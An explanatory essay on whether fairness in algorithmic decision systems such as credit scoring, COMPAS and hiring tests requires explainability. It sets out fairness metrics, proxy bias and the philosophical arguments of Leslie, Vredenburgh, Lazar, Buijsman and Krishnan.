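# Does fairness in AI systems require explainability? The argument, its limits and the role of domain expertise

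## What it means to explain an AI system and to call it fair

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can get true and understandable reasons for a system's design and outputs. People use "fairness" to describe both how a system's benefits and mistakes fall on different people or groups and how it reaches its decisions. Guidelines and research papers often claim that nobody can call an AI system fair unless someone can explain its design and outputs. The demand for explanation is common. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability.

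Supporters of the claim that fairness requires explainability mean different things by it. Some hold that giving reasons is part of treating a person fairly (the procedural form), some that people need explanations to find out whether a system is fair (the evidential form), and some that engineers need them to repair an unfair system (the corrective form). Some opponents think it is enough to test a system's outputs, by comparing results across groups or by changing one fact about an applicant to see whether the result changes. Others think makers should explain what a system is for and how they built it, but not its inner workings. Still others doubt that tests or explanations mean much to someone without domain knowledge, which is knowledge of what the data in a field mean, how they arise and which reasons count as legitimate there. The argument has mostly concerned lending, criminal justice,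 hiring and medicine.

### How a model comes to score people

Suppose a lender wants a computer to sort its loan applications. Its records show past borrowers' incomes, debts, years in their jobs, missed payments, and whether they repaid. Its engineers choose a target, the outcome to predict, which here is repayment. They also choose inputs, the facts used to predict it. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a formula until the formula's predictions for past borrowers are as close as possible to what those borrowers did. The finished formula, called the model, gives each new applicant a score that estimates their chance of repayment. The lender approves everyone who scores above some threshold.

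If the model gives people lower scores for missed payments, that is because borrowers with missed payments repaid less often in the records, not because anyone wrote a rule. But people still made many choices in building and using the model. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) divides this work into collecting data, preparing it, developing a model, evaluating it on cases held back from training, turning its scores into decisions, and putting it to use. A different choice at any of these steps could change who gets a loan.

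If a lender's score is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.8 will repay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022) that this does not mean any one of them has a personal 80% chance of repaying. The lender treats each applicant as typical of people with similar records, so someone whose circumstances the records do not capture gets a score that fits other people.

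### Secrecy and complexity

A black box is a system whose inputs and decisions outsiders can see but whose reasons they cannot, because it is secret, too complex to follow, or both. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates these two causes, which need different remedies. A contract, a law or a court order can require the owner of a secret model to disclose it. Disclosure helps much less with a neural network, a type of model that passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic. Someone with the complete list of its numbers still could not say in words why it refused one applicant and accepted another.

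The two often occur together. COMPAS is a commercial product that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its vendor keeps the formula secret, and the formula uses more than 130 factors. Yet Rudin reports that a published three-rule model, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. This suggests that the courts gained no accuracy by using an opaque model, though it does not show how COMPAS works.

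Secrecy can hide a model's training target as well as its formula. For example, Barocas and colleagues analyse data on one of the proprietary scores that US credit bureaus sell, and note that outsiders cannot tell what its makers trained it to predict.

### Explaining a design and explaining an output

A design explanation describes a system's purpose, target, data, inputs and tests, and the choices behind them. An output explanation describes why the system gave a particular result or behaves as it generally does. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes nearly the same distinction between "process-based" and "outcome-based" explanations in *What goes into an explanation?* That page is part of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute that is now under review because of a data law that took effect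 in June 2025.

For the lender, a design explanation would cover which years of borrowers the records come from, what counts as repayment, who picked the inputs and how the model performed for different groups. An output explanation would be that one applicant's score fell below the threshold mainly because of her debts and short time in her job. A lender can provide either without the other. It can thoroughly document the design of a neural network whose individual decisions nobody understands, or send a refusal letter that gives true reasons without describing the data.

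The dispute depends partly on how broadly "explanation" is defined. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a narrow sense, which covers only a system's inner workings, with a broad sense, which covers anything that helps people understand the system, including its makers' motives and statistics on its results. In the broad sense, a table of approval rates by group counts as an explanation. The claim that fairness requires explanation is then hard to deny, but supporters of output testing would accept most of what it requires. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the narrow sense.

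The lender can provide an output explanation in two ways. The first is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly. It might be a short list of rules, or a score that adds points for each year in a job and subtracts points for each missed payment. An applicant can add up her own points, so the model is its own explanation. Rudin argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions, and adds that what counts as interpretable varies from field to field.

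The other route is a post hoc explanation, which engineers produce by applying a second method to a black-box model after training it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and the algorithm that explains it as two distinct systems. Some of these methods are global and describe the model's overall behaviour, while local methods explain a single prediction. A local explanation might list the inputs that weighed most, or give a counterfactual, which is a change that would have altered the result, such as an income $200 higher. Because the second algorithm is separate from the model, its explanations of the model can be wrong.

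People can easily mistake an accurate explanation of a model's decision for an explanation of the facts it predicts, or for a justification of the decision. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can predict default well from inputs that correlate with its causes but don't cause it, so an answer to the first question may not answer the second. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019), a guide for project teams, also separates explanation from justification. It lists three tasks: justify the process, explain the outcome in plain language, and justify the outcome. A lender that truthfully tells an applicant her postcode counted against her has explained the outcome but has not shown that a postcode is an acceptable reason.

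### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The lender's engineers want to find faults. An explanation may show them that the model relies on something absurd, such as the way one branch types its dates, and they can then correct the data and retrain the model. The loan officers who use the scores need to decide when to rely on a score and when to overrule it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim for such users as appropriate trust. The danger is that a persuasive explanation can also create unjustified trust, where users rely on an output more than the evidence for its correctness or fairness warrants.

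*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) contrasts managers, who may care most about whether the system helps staff decide and cuts costs, with the people it scores, who may want to know whether it discriminates. These interests can conflict. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman it refused that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both explanations could be true of the model, and the bank chooses the one that suits its interests.

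O'Shaughnessy observes that when only developers use explanations, the same firm produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it. This is why outside reviewers such as auditors, researchers and journalists want evidence other than what the firm selects for them.

Regulators want to check whether conduct follows the rules, and sometimes to change that conduct. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses credit must state specific reasons. O'Shaughnessy finds two aims behind this duty. The first is to educate consumers so that they can improve their credit or have errors fixed. The second is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must state their reasons will avoid reasons they cannot defend. Evidence that letters giving these reasons confuse people counts mainly against the first aim, because the second could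 succeed even if no applicant read them.

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, find that the European Union's AI Act mainly regulates providers, who develop systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Their case is a hospital tool that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, so that a coordinator can decide whom to move when beds run out. The Act contains little about what the coordinator, who uses the prediction, or the patient, who is affected by it, needs to understand.

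A person affected by an AI system's decision may want either recourse or contestation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the two. In recourse, she accepts the decision as correct and asks what to change to get a better one. In contestation, she believes the decision is wrong and wants it reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as the provision of information she can use to demand that a decision be revoked. That information need not concern the model's inner logic. For example, it would help her to know that the model was very uncertain about her case, even though this does not explain the decision.

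*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns by letter that the lender refused her for insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. The letter meets a duty to explain, but she cannot tell from it whether the lender had the right figures for her debts, or whether it approved other people with the same record.

### How bias gets in without anyone intending it

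A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A model can disadvantage people who share such a characteristic even if its developers don't intend it to. Suresh and Guttag think the usual diagnosis, "biased data", is too vague to act on. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She adds photographs of women and the gap shrinks. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from past human ratings, and it gives women lower scores. He adds more records of women and nothing changes, because the ratings themselves were biased. Both systems' outputs are worse for women, but the repair each one needs depends on the cause.

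In the colleague's case, the problem was the target. Targets are usually stand-ins for what people care about, such as an arrest for a crime or a manager's rating for ability. Even "default" on a loan has no single meaning. In the US Federal Reserve data that Barocas and colleagues examine, people performed badly if, within a set period, they fell 90 days behind on any account or acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account. By this definition, a borrower who fell three months behind during an illness and then paid everything back performed badly.

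The data can mislead in other ways. The lender knows whether its past borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If it once refused most applicants from a district, it has little data on whether borrowers there repay. Even complete and accurate records can perpetuate an old injustice, because they describe the world as it was.

Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs mostly fails as a safeguard when there are many inputs, because some of them are proxies, which carry information about the attribute without naming it. A postcode can be a proxy for race. Even weak proxies can be informative in combination. Barocas and colleagues note that a visit to the website Pinterest was slightly more likely to come from a woman. One visit is weak evidence of gender, but a whole browsing history contains enough such hints to predict it fairly accurately.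 If a model would have used the deleted attribute, training will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining inputs and produce much the same decisions. Banning every proxy isn't a solution either, because some are legitimately useful. Income may be correlated with race, for example, but a lender still has good reason to ask about it. Deciding which inputs are justified in this way requires domain knowledge.

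Finally, a model can be less accurate for some people than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit records for 50 million US consumers with data on mortgages and social characteristics. By a standard measure of predictive power, a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting later default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. To find the cause, they trained separate models for each group and gave groups different weights in training. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with advanced models and hundreds of inputs. Much of the gap came from these applicants' credit files, which often covered few loans or few years.

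In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for everyone would cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. Someone who inspected only the scoring formula could find nothing wrong with it, so the helpful explanation here is an explanation of the data.

### Counting fairness in outcomes

Suppose the lender's model now scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 would repay a loan. The model approves 60 people, of whom 50 would repay. In group B, 40 would repay, and the model approves 30, of whom 25 would repay. (Only an invented lender can have these figures, since a real one never learns what the people it refused would have done.)

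| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60/100 = 0.60 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Share of good payers approved | 50/60 = 0.83 | 25/40 = 0.63 |
| Share of bad payers approved | 10/40 = 0.25 | 5/60 = 0.08 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 50/60 = 0.83 | 25/30 = 0.83 |

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to essentially three. *Independence* requires equal approval rates, or P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B). The lender falls far short of this because it approves group B at half the rate of group A. Discussions of US discrimination law often use 80% as a rough minimum for that ratio.

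*Separation* requires equal error rates among people who would behave alike, so P(approved | would repay) and P(approved | would not repay) must each be the same in both groups. Both kinds of error in this model favour group A. It rejects 15 of the 40 people in group B who would repay (38%), against 10 of the 60 in group A (17%), and it approves people who would not repay three times as often in group A as in group B.

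*Sufficiency* requires that people who receive the same decision be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. P(would repay | approved) is 0.83 in both groups, so a manager who reviewed only approved loans would see no difference in repayment between the groups. Strictly, the criterion also covers refusals, where there is a small difference. Of the people the model refused, 75% in group A and 79% in group B would have failed to repay.

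The lender can therefore defend itself with the last line of the table, a refused applicant from group B can accuse it of unfairness with the other three, and both are calculating correctly. Better engineering will not usually resolve this conflict, because when groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model cannot in general meet any two of the three criteria at once. The lender's defence is also weaker than it sounds, because ordinary training tends to produce scores that come close to sufficiency even when nobody is aiming for fairness, as Barocas and colleagues show, although sufficiency is often lost when the scores are turned into yes-or-no decisions.

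Equal rates can also hide bad treatment. Suppose the lender, under orders to equalise its approval rates, picks 30 more people at random from the 70 it refused in group B. Only six or seven of them would repay. Both groups now have 60 approvals, but about 29 of the borrowers in group B will default, against 10 in group A, and those defaults will make group B look riskier in next year's records. Barocas and colleagues describe an employer who hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other.

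### Fair results and fair procedures

Everything in the table concerns outcome fairness, which people judge by how results and errors are distributed among individuals or groups. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, including the reasons behind it and the chance to contest it. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) treats these as the two fundamental aspects of fair decision-making and calls outcome fairness "distributive". Deck and colleagues cite psychologists who add truthful information and respectful treatment as separate dimensions.

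A lottery could meet fairness criteria for results while ignoring applicants' merits. If the lender drew 45 names from each group, approval rates would be equal, which satisfies independence. On average, good payers from both groups would also have the same chance of a loan, as would bad payers, which satisfies separation. But years of careful repayment would not improve an applicant's chances, and the lender could give her no reason for a refusal.

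Procedures can also produce errors that barely affect group averages. COMPAS scores depend on answers that staff enter by hand. Rudin calculates that if staff get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error, and two people with identical histories may receive different bail decisions by accident. These errors could be equally common in every group and still be unfair to each person affected.

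Researchers disagree about where to look for procedural fairness. Some look inside the model. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* describes work that uses explanation methods to capture a model's decision process and measure how fairly it treats groups. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Xiang and Raji consider this focus on the model too narrow from a legal point of view and would examine the system around the algorithm and how people use it. By their standard, a lender whose model weighed every input identically for both groups could still be acting unfairly if an applicant had no one to contact about a wrong debt figure on her file.

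## The case that fairness cannot be assessed without explanation

In *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, written for teams that build AI systems for the UK public sector, David Leslie of The Alan Turing Institute says that understanding the logic and inner workings of these systems is "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". He argues that bias can lie deep in the way a model combines its inputs. A team that can't work out which factors drove the model's behaviour may not be able to tell how or why the model went wrong, so the team can't finish finding and reducing discrimination.

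The guide's three tasks (justifying the process, explaining the outcome and justifying the outcome) depend on one another. To justify an outcome, the team assesses its explanation of that outcome against the standards it adopted at the start. Without an explanation, the team cannot do this and can at most show that it worked carefully.

Leslie uses "inner workings" to mean the part each component of a model plays in producing the result. Repeating the arithmetic is not enough, since anyone with a neural network's parameters could do that. In the simplest statistical models, a single number shows how much the prediction rises or falls when an input changes.

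The guide is also less absolute than its best-known sentence suggests. Leslie accepts that the most effective systems for recognising images or speech will probably be opaque. He allows a team to use a black box if it has thought through the risks and added tools that explain the results well enough for the field in question, which takes domain knowledge to judge. His precondition is therefore adequate explanation, and systems that could do more harm need more of it.

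All three forms of the claim appear in his guide, but they rest on different premises, and someone can consistently accept one and reject another.

### The same results from different reasons

The evidential form runs as follows:

1. Whether a system is fair depends partly on the reasons it uses, as well as on its results.
2. Systems that use different reasons can produce the same results.
3. So nobody can tell from the results alone which reasons a system used.
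4. The only other way to find out is to get an explanation of the system.
5. So nobody can know that a system is fair without an explanation of it.

Take the lender that approved 30 of its 100 applicants from group B, of whom 25 would repay. A model that refuses people with high debts could produce these figures, and so could one that refuses everyone who lives in a certain district. Suppose the 100 applicants divide like this:

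| Applicants in group B | Number | Would repay | Debt model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debts, live elsewhere | 20 | 17 | approves | approves |
| Low debts, live in the district | 10 | 8 | approves | refuses |
| High debts, live elsewhere | 10 | 8 | refuses | approves |
| High debts, live in the district | 60 | 7 | refuses | refuses |

Each model approves 30 people, of whom 25 would repay, so the approval rate and both error rates are the same. If the models also match in group A, no comparison of the two groups will distinguish one model from the other. Yet their decisions differ for 20 people. The postcode model turns down ten people with low debts, eight of whom would have repaid, because of where they live. If most residents of the district belong to one ethnic group, the model is also using a proxy for ethnicity.

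That makes the second premise hard to deny, but the first is more open to dispute. Someone who judges fairness only by how approvals and errors are distributed across groups will think the two models equally fair and see no need to find out which one the lender uses. The evidential form of the argument therefore depends on an idea from the procedural form, that a decision should rest on the right reasons.

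Opponents can also dispute the fourth premise. A reviewer who can run the lender's model could change only the postcode on an application and see whether the decision changes. She would learn that postcode matters without any explanation of how the model works. Supporters can reply that she had to suspect postcodes first. If the model uses hundreds of inputs, many of which act as proxies when combined, she may not know which ones to change, and an explanation could help her choose.

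Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as Evidence of Fair Decisions*, uses a real case to introduce his answer to what an explanation must contain to count as evidence of fairness. Bank of America refused a credit card to a Californian named Joseph, although his FICO score was 820 out of a possible 850. The bank's letter cited a second score from a company called SageStream, which used a neural network and data on phone accounts, utility bills, payday loans and the like. Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated the score and got no satisfactory answer. Leben thinks that people in Joseph's position mainly want to find out whether the decision was justified, and care how the model works only if knowing that helps them find out.

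He takes his standard of fairness from liberal egalitarian philosophy. On the version he adopts, an institution may treat two people differently only because of things that were plausibly under their control. Two kinds of counterfactual then count as evidence:

- Positive evidence shows that a change within the applicant's power would have got her the loan. The easier the change, the better the evidence. Paying $2,000 off her debts is a better answer than paying off $5,000, and much better than paying off $5,000 and changing careers.
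- Negative evidence shows that a change in something irrelevant, such as her sex or race, would not have got her the loan.

Leben thinks a good explanation of a refusal must include both of these and needs nothing else. A ranking of the most influential factors, or advice on improving one's score, is optional.

Critics object that race isn't a simple fact that can be changed while the rest of a person's life stays the same. Leben largely concedes this, but answers that the test really varies the features that best predict race, and that it still gives evidence about whether those features played much part in the decision. Another difficulty is that engineers can produce both of his counterfactuals by altering an application and rerunning the model, as output testers do. His argument gives people a strong claim to know how a model responds to changes in their circumstances, but it gives less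 support to Leslie's demand for an understanding of the model's inner workings.

Leben's verdicts also depend on his standard of fairness. Some companies now use facts such as the education of an applicant's parents to predict repayment. Leben holds that this is always unfair in a credit decision, because nobody chooses their parents' education. A utilitarian, who judges a practice by its overall effects on welfare, might allow it, so the two could reach opposite verdicts from the same accurate explanation.

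### Reasons as part of fair treatment

If explanations matter only as evidence, better evidence could replace them. The procedural form of the argument rules this out because it holds that institutions owe people reasons even when their decisions are correct.

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and its makers kept it secret. Fired teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs, and Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that Bax's complaint is about a right. On the account of rights she uses, people have a right to a protection if it serves an important interest that is under threat, nothing else protects that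 interest equally well, and the burden of providing it is tolerable.

The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which covers being able to have a say in the rules, plan how to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. It matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others, such as courts and welfare offices. Punishing people is illegitimate if they had no chance to learn the rule and follow it. Competition for jobs or university places is unfair if only some applicants know what the selectors want.

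One objection is that people need only evidence of mistreatment, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh tests this objection on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in the US in 2012 and 2013. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and the friend's tip was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency, although no employer had given an explanation.

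But Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh asks how many applicants without such a father would have understood what a "red" score implied. Some employers use credit scores in hiring as a sign of trustworthiness. A rejected applicant who learns only that her credit score counted against her is unlikely to know this, or that the scores may be a poor guide to trustworthiness. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer considers the score relevant.

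Vredenburgh places a fairly modest burden on institutions. They must state the main rules they apply and their reasons for them, and people must have free access to experts who can help them use this information, as caseworkers do in a welfare system. She does not require a detailed account of how a model reached each result. A complex model may make the decisions while simpler rules explain them, although she accepts that a simplified account can be inaccurate and can give people an illusion of understanding.

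She is stricter where a decision imposes a harm or withholds something a person is entitled to. In those cases, she holds that an institution must not use an opaque system if people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules. For many benefits, she thinks it can be enough to test the outputs first and demand reasons once a suspicious pattern appears, as US discrimination law does in hiring. On her view, output testing and explanation therefore work together.

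Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from power instead of individual interests. Those who use AI to decide who gets welfare, credit or bail have power over people who have no comparable power over them. Lazar argues that good results alone don't justify this power unless the stakes are overwhelming. The powerful must also follow proper procedures, which he calls legitimacy, and have the right to decide, which he calls authority. A reasonably competent member of the community must be able to check that both are present, a requirement he calls publicity. This is possible only if the powerful can explain their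 decisions.

The argument depends most on the step from legitimacy and authority to publicity. Lazar supports this step by imagining a town that secretly uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. A stranger then orders you to pick up rubbish that you didn't drop. He may be one of the thousand, but neither he nor anyone else can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give its constables authority and failed.

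Lazar reasons similarly about equality. How people understand a social relationship is part of what that relationship is, so people who cannot tell whether an institution treats them as equals do not stand as equals towards it. This is the boldest step in the argument, and a critic could reply that a court applying one rule to everybody treats them alike even if it does so secretly. The secrecy might be seriously wrong without being unfair. In that case, Lazar would have shown that legitimate power needs explanation, but not that fairness does.

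If Lazar is right, the explanation is owed more to the public that authorises the power than to the person who gets the decision. It has to be available on request, but it can describe the system as a whole without covering every case. Where openness would help people cheat, officials can give the explanation to elected representatives in private. The explanation should cover the system's rules and data, whether the system treats like cases alike, and who made which choices. Lazar also wants to know how easily the result could have been different. Engineers can often choose among several models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about particular people. If the model they choose rejects someone whom another would have accepted, she has lost out through an arbitrary choice, and she could not discover this from the accuracy figures.

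Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, as when a patient prefers a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. He agrees about the patient but gives three reasons why the case is special: doctors can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A lender is in a weaker position on all three counts, since it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it gains from some decisions that hurt applicants.

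He argues that nobody needs access to human officials' private motives, in answer to the complaint that they can't truly explain themselves either. An official can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her, and an institution that uses an algorithm could in principle show the same.

Lazar's argument applies less clearly to a private lender than to a court. He thinks ordinary companies act with the community's permission, not in its name, so they must be able to show that they have that permission but may not have to meet the full procedural standards. The exception is a company that governs on the public's behalf, as social media platforms do when they enforce copyright law. Vredenburgh's argument applies more directly to private lenders, because it covers private institutions that distribute goods people need to carry out their reasonable life plans,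 and she counts credit as one of those goods.

### Contesting and repairing decisions

The corrective form of the argument concerns how to repair an unfair system. Similar unfair results can have different causes, and the right repair depends on the cause. If only an explanation can reveal the cause, nobody can reliably repair the system without one. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* that how anyone should act on an explanation depends heavily on whether a bias comes from the system or reflects inequality in society. A lender can retrain a model to correct errors in how it uses its data, but retraining will not add to the short credit histories of people who have rarely been able to borrow.

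*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument and addresses it to people who care only about results. Some of them hold that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation, and the philosopher Krishnan adds that outcome figures are enough to find bias. Buijsman replies that they are measuring the wrong thing, because a model seldom makes a high-stakes decision alone. People use its output to make the final decision, and they may rely on it too much or too little. Institutions also improve over the years by finding and correcting their mistakes, so an accurate model that makes this harder could lead to worse decisions in the long run.

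Buijsman examines what a person needs to contest a decision. If a lender has the wrong figure for a loan applicant's debts, or is missing a document, she needs to see the data. But she may accept all the facts in her file and still think the lender reasoned badly, for example by treating six months at home with a baby as if she had been unable to find work. She cannot challenge that reasoning without knowing what it was, and Buijsman sees no good alternative to explanation here.

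Buijsman considers whether a procedure proposed by Henin and Le Métayer could get round the problem. A person suggests a different dividing line between approval and refusal, and the institution must show that its own line is better overall. Buijsman doubts that this would work for an opaque system, because nobody knows exactly where its lines run. Finding another model that would have approved the applicant does not show that the model is better. To justify a switch, someone would have to say what the first model got wrong in her case.

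Engineers also need explanations to prevent mistakes from recurring. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. People could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but Buijsman expects many errors to be subtler and to offer fewer clues.

He admits that expecting precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Engineers who know why a neural network fails often have little choice but to retrain it on different data. Researchers have begun to find and alter the internal parts of networks that cause particular behaviour, but these parts interact, so changing them can have unintended effects. The corrective argument is therefore stronger for applicants who want to contest a decision than for engineers who want to fix the model.

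Having argued for explanation, Buijsman doesn't conclude that institutions must give up opaque AI. He thinks the requirement applies to the decision, which a person must be able to explain even if nobody can explain the AI. Everything then depends on the job that the AI does, and he gives three examples of jobs that he thinks are acceptable:

- In one hospital project, a system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests for patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors make the diagnosis from test results that they understand, and can explain it without mentioning the AI.
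- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either of them raised a concern, the patient went for further tests.
- A health insurer lets an AI system pay claims that get a high enough score. All other claims go to an employee, who assesses them without AI help and can give reasons for any rejection.

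Buijsman would avoid systems whose output is nearly the final decision, as when a loan officer merely checks a system's recommendation to refuse a loan. An opaque system of this kind might still produce better results, and he concedes that the argument from outcomes would then give no reason to reject it. Vredenburgh's and Lazar's arguments against it would still apply.

Explaining every refusal is not enough when the unfairness lies in who is approved without review. Suppose the lender copied the insurer's arrangement, so that the model approved high scorers at once and an officer judged everyone else without seeing the score. Every refusal would then come with a person's reasons. But among people who would not repay, the lender's model approved those in group A three times as often as those in group B. Nobody would contest those approvals, so nobody would have to explain them, and applicants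 from group B would still face the officer's stricter review more often.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Many researchers make the link between explanation and fairness without an argument as careful as these. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, collected 175 articles, all from 2016 or later, and sorted what they claimed into seven types. According to these claims, explanations:

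1. help to achieve fairness in some general sense;
2. let people report whether a system meets formal definitions of fairness;
3. let people analyse where unfairness comes from;
4. let people reduce it;
5. inform people's own judgements of fairness;
6. make people see a system as fairer;
7. let people build their own ideas of fairness into a system.

The second, third and fifth are versions of the evidential form, and the fourth and seventh are close to the corrective one. The sixth fits poorly with the rest, since an explanation can make an unfair system look fair.

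The survey finds three common faults. Many claims are vague and simplistic, many lack a stated moral basis, and many credit explanation methods with abilities they don't have. The moral basis is often missing when articles use an explanation to confirm that a model gives little weight to sex or race, on the assumption that ignoring these attributes is fair. Deck and colleagues give the example of university admissions tests. Families with money can pay for coaching and a second attempt, so the same score may predict different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may judge applicants more fairly. The same articles can also overstate what the explanation shows. Two popular post hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a result but do not allow for correlations between inputs, so they can report that sex had hardly any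 influence while other inputs carry the same information.

Within the first type, the survey distinguishes two strong claims that are easy to confuse. One is that explanation is necessary for fairness, so no unexplained system is fair. The survey quotes Leslie's "precondition" sentence as an example. The other is that explanation is sufficient for fairness, so every explained system is fair. For this claim, the survey quotes writers who describe explainability as a capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness".

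The survey objects that anyone can use a model's approval and error rates to show that it meets a formal definition of fairness, without explaining the model. This is correct, and it refutes Leslie's sentence if "fairness" means equal rates. But it doesn't affect the narrower claim Vredenburgh and Lazar defend, that an institution must have acceptable reasons and be able to give them.

Explainability is not sufficient for fairness on any reading of the claim. A lender could replace its model with the single rule "refuse everyone from this district" and print the rule on its website. The decisions would be fully transparent, but residents with low debts would still be refused loans. Explanation also achieves little on its own. The survey cites a psychologist's list of six elements of fair procedure, one of which is that people can get a wrong decision corrected, and that requires an appeals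 process. Vredenburgh similarly argues that a welfare claimant who knows exactly why she was refused benefits can't overturn the refusal if she has nowhere to appeal.

Vredenburgh and Lazar both discuss a rule that was simple to explain but unfair. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, the government used an automated system to find people who had received too much in benefits. The system took a person's income for the year and assumed it had been earned evenly across all 26 fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the six months when she earned nothing. The system would credit her with $1,000 in each fortnight and bill her for benefits to which she had been fully entitled. The calculation goes wrong for people with seasonal or insecure jobs, who are the most likely to need benefits. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised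 the method, people were able to correct mistaken debts without learning any details of how the system had handled their own cases.

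## The case that testing outputs is enough

Some philosophers think the demand for explanation confuses a means with an end. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people who complain about black boxes often want something else, such as a decision they can justify or one that doesn't discriminate, and that an explanation is one way to get it. If they treat the missing explanation as the problem, they will overlook other ways to get what they want.

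Krishnan also argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature makes a model interpretable. Like Martens and colleagues, she separates the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability* quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave a certain answer, describes how their neurons are firing, which could be true but no use to the person asking.

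According to Buijsman, Krishnan's answer on discrimination is that outcome figures can reveal bias and that engineers can then reduce it, even in a model nobody can explain. If the law allows separate thresholds, the lender could, for example, lower the score that applicants from group B need until it approves the same share of good payers in both groups. It would need to know people's scores and whether they repay, but not how the model arrives at a score. She doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the idea of interpretability.

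### Trusting a model because it works

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a related argument about medicine. They imagine a black-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, doctors may believe its results, without anyone having to follow the computation, if the process that produces them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Developers can gather evidence of this by comparing the outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and by checking that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model. They can also look at how earlier systems fared in use and ask experts for their judgement.

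Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools can replace such evidence. Suppose engineers build a second program to show how a skin cancer classifier uses the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor gets an appealing explanation, but she needs some reason to believe that it matches how the classifier works. If the second program is opaque too, she has the same problem with that program. This is a good objection to relying on post hoc explanations alone, but it is weaker against interpretable models, which need no second program.

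Buijsman counts the philosopher Alex London among those who put accuracy first. London points out that doctors have often had no theory of why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need.

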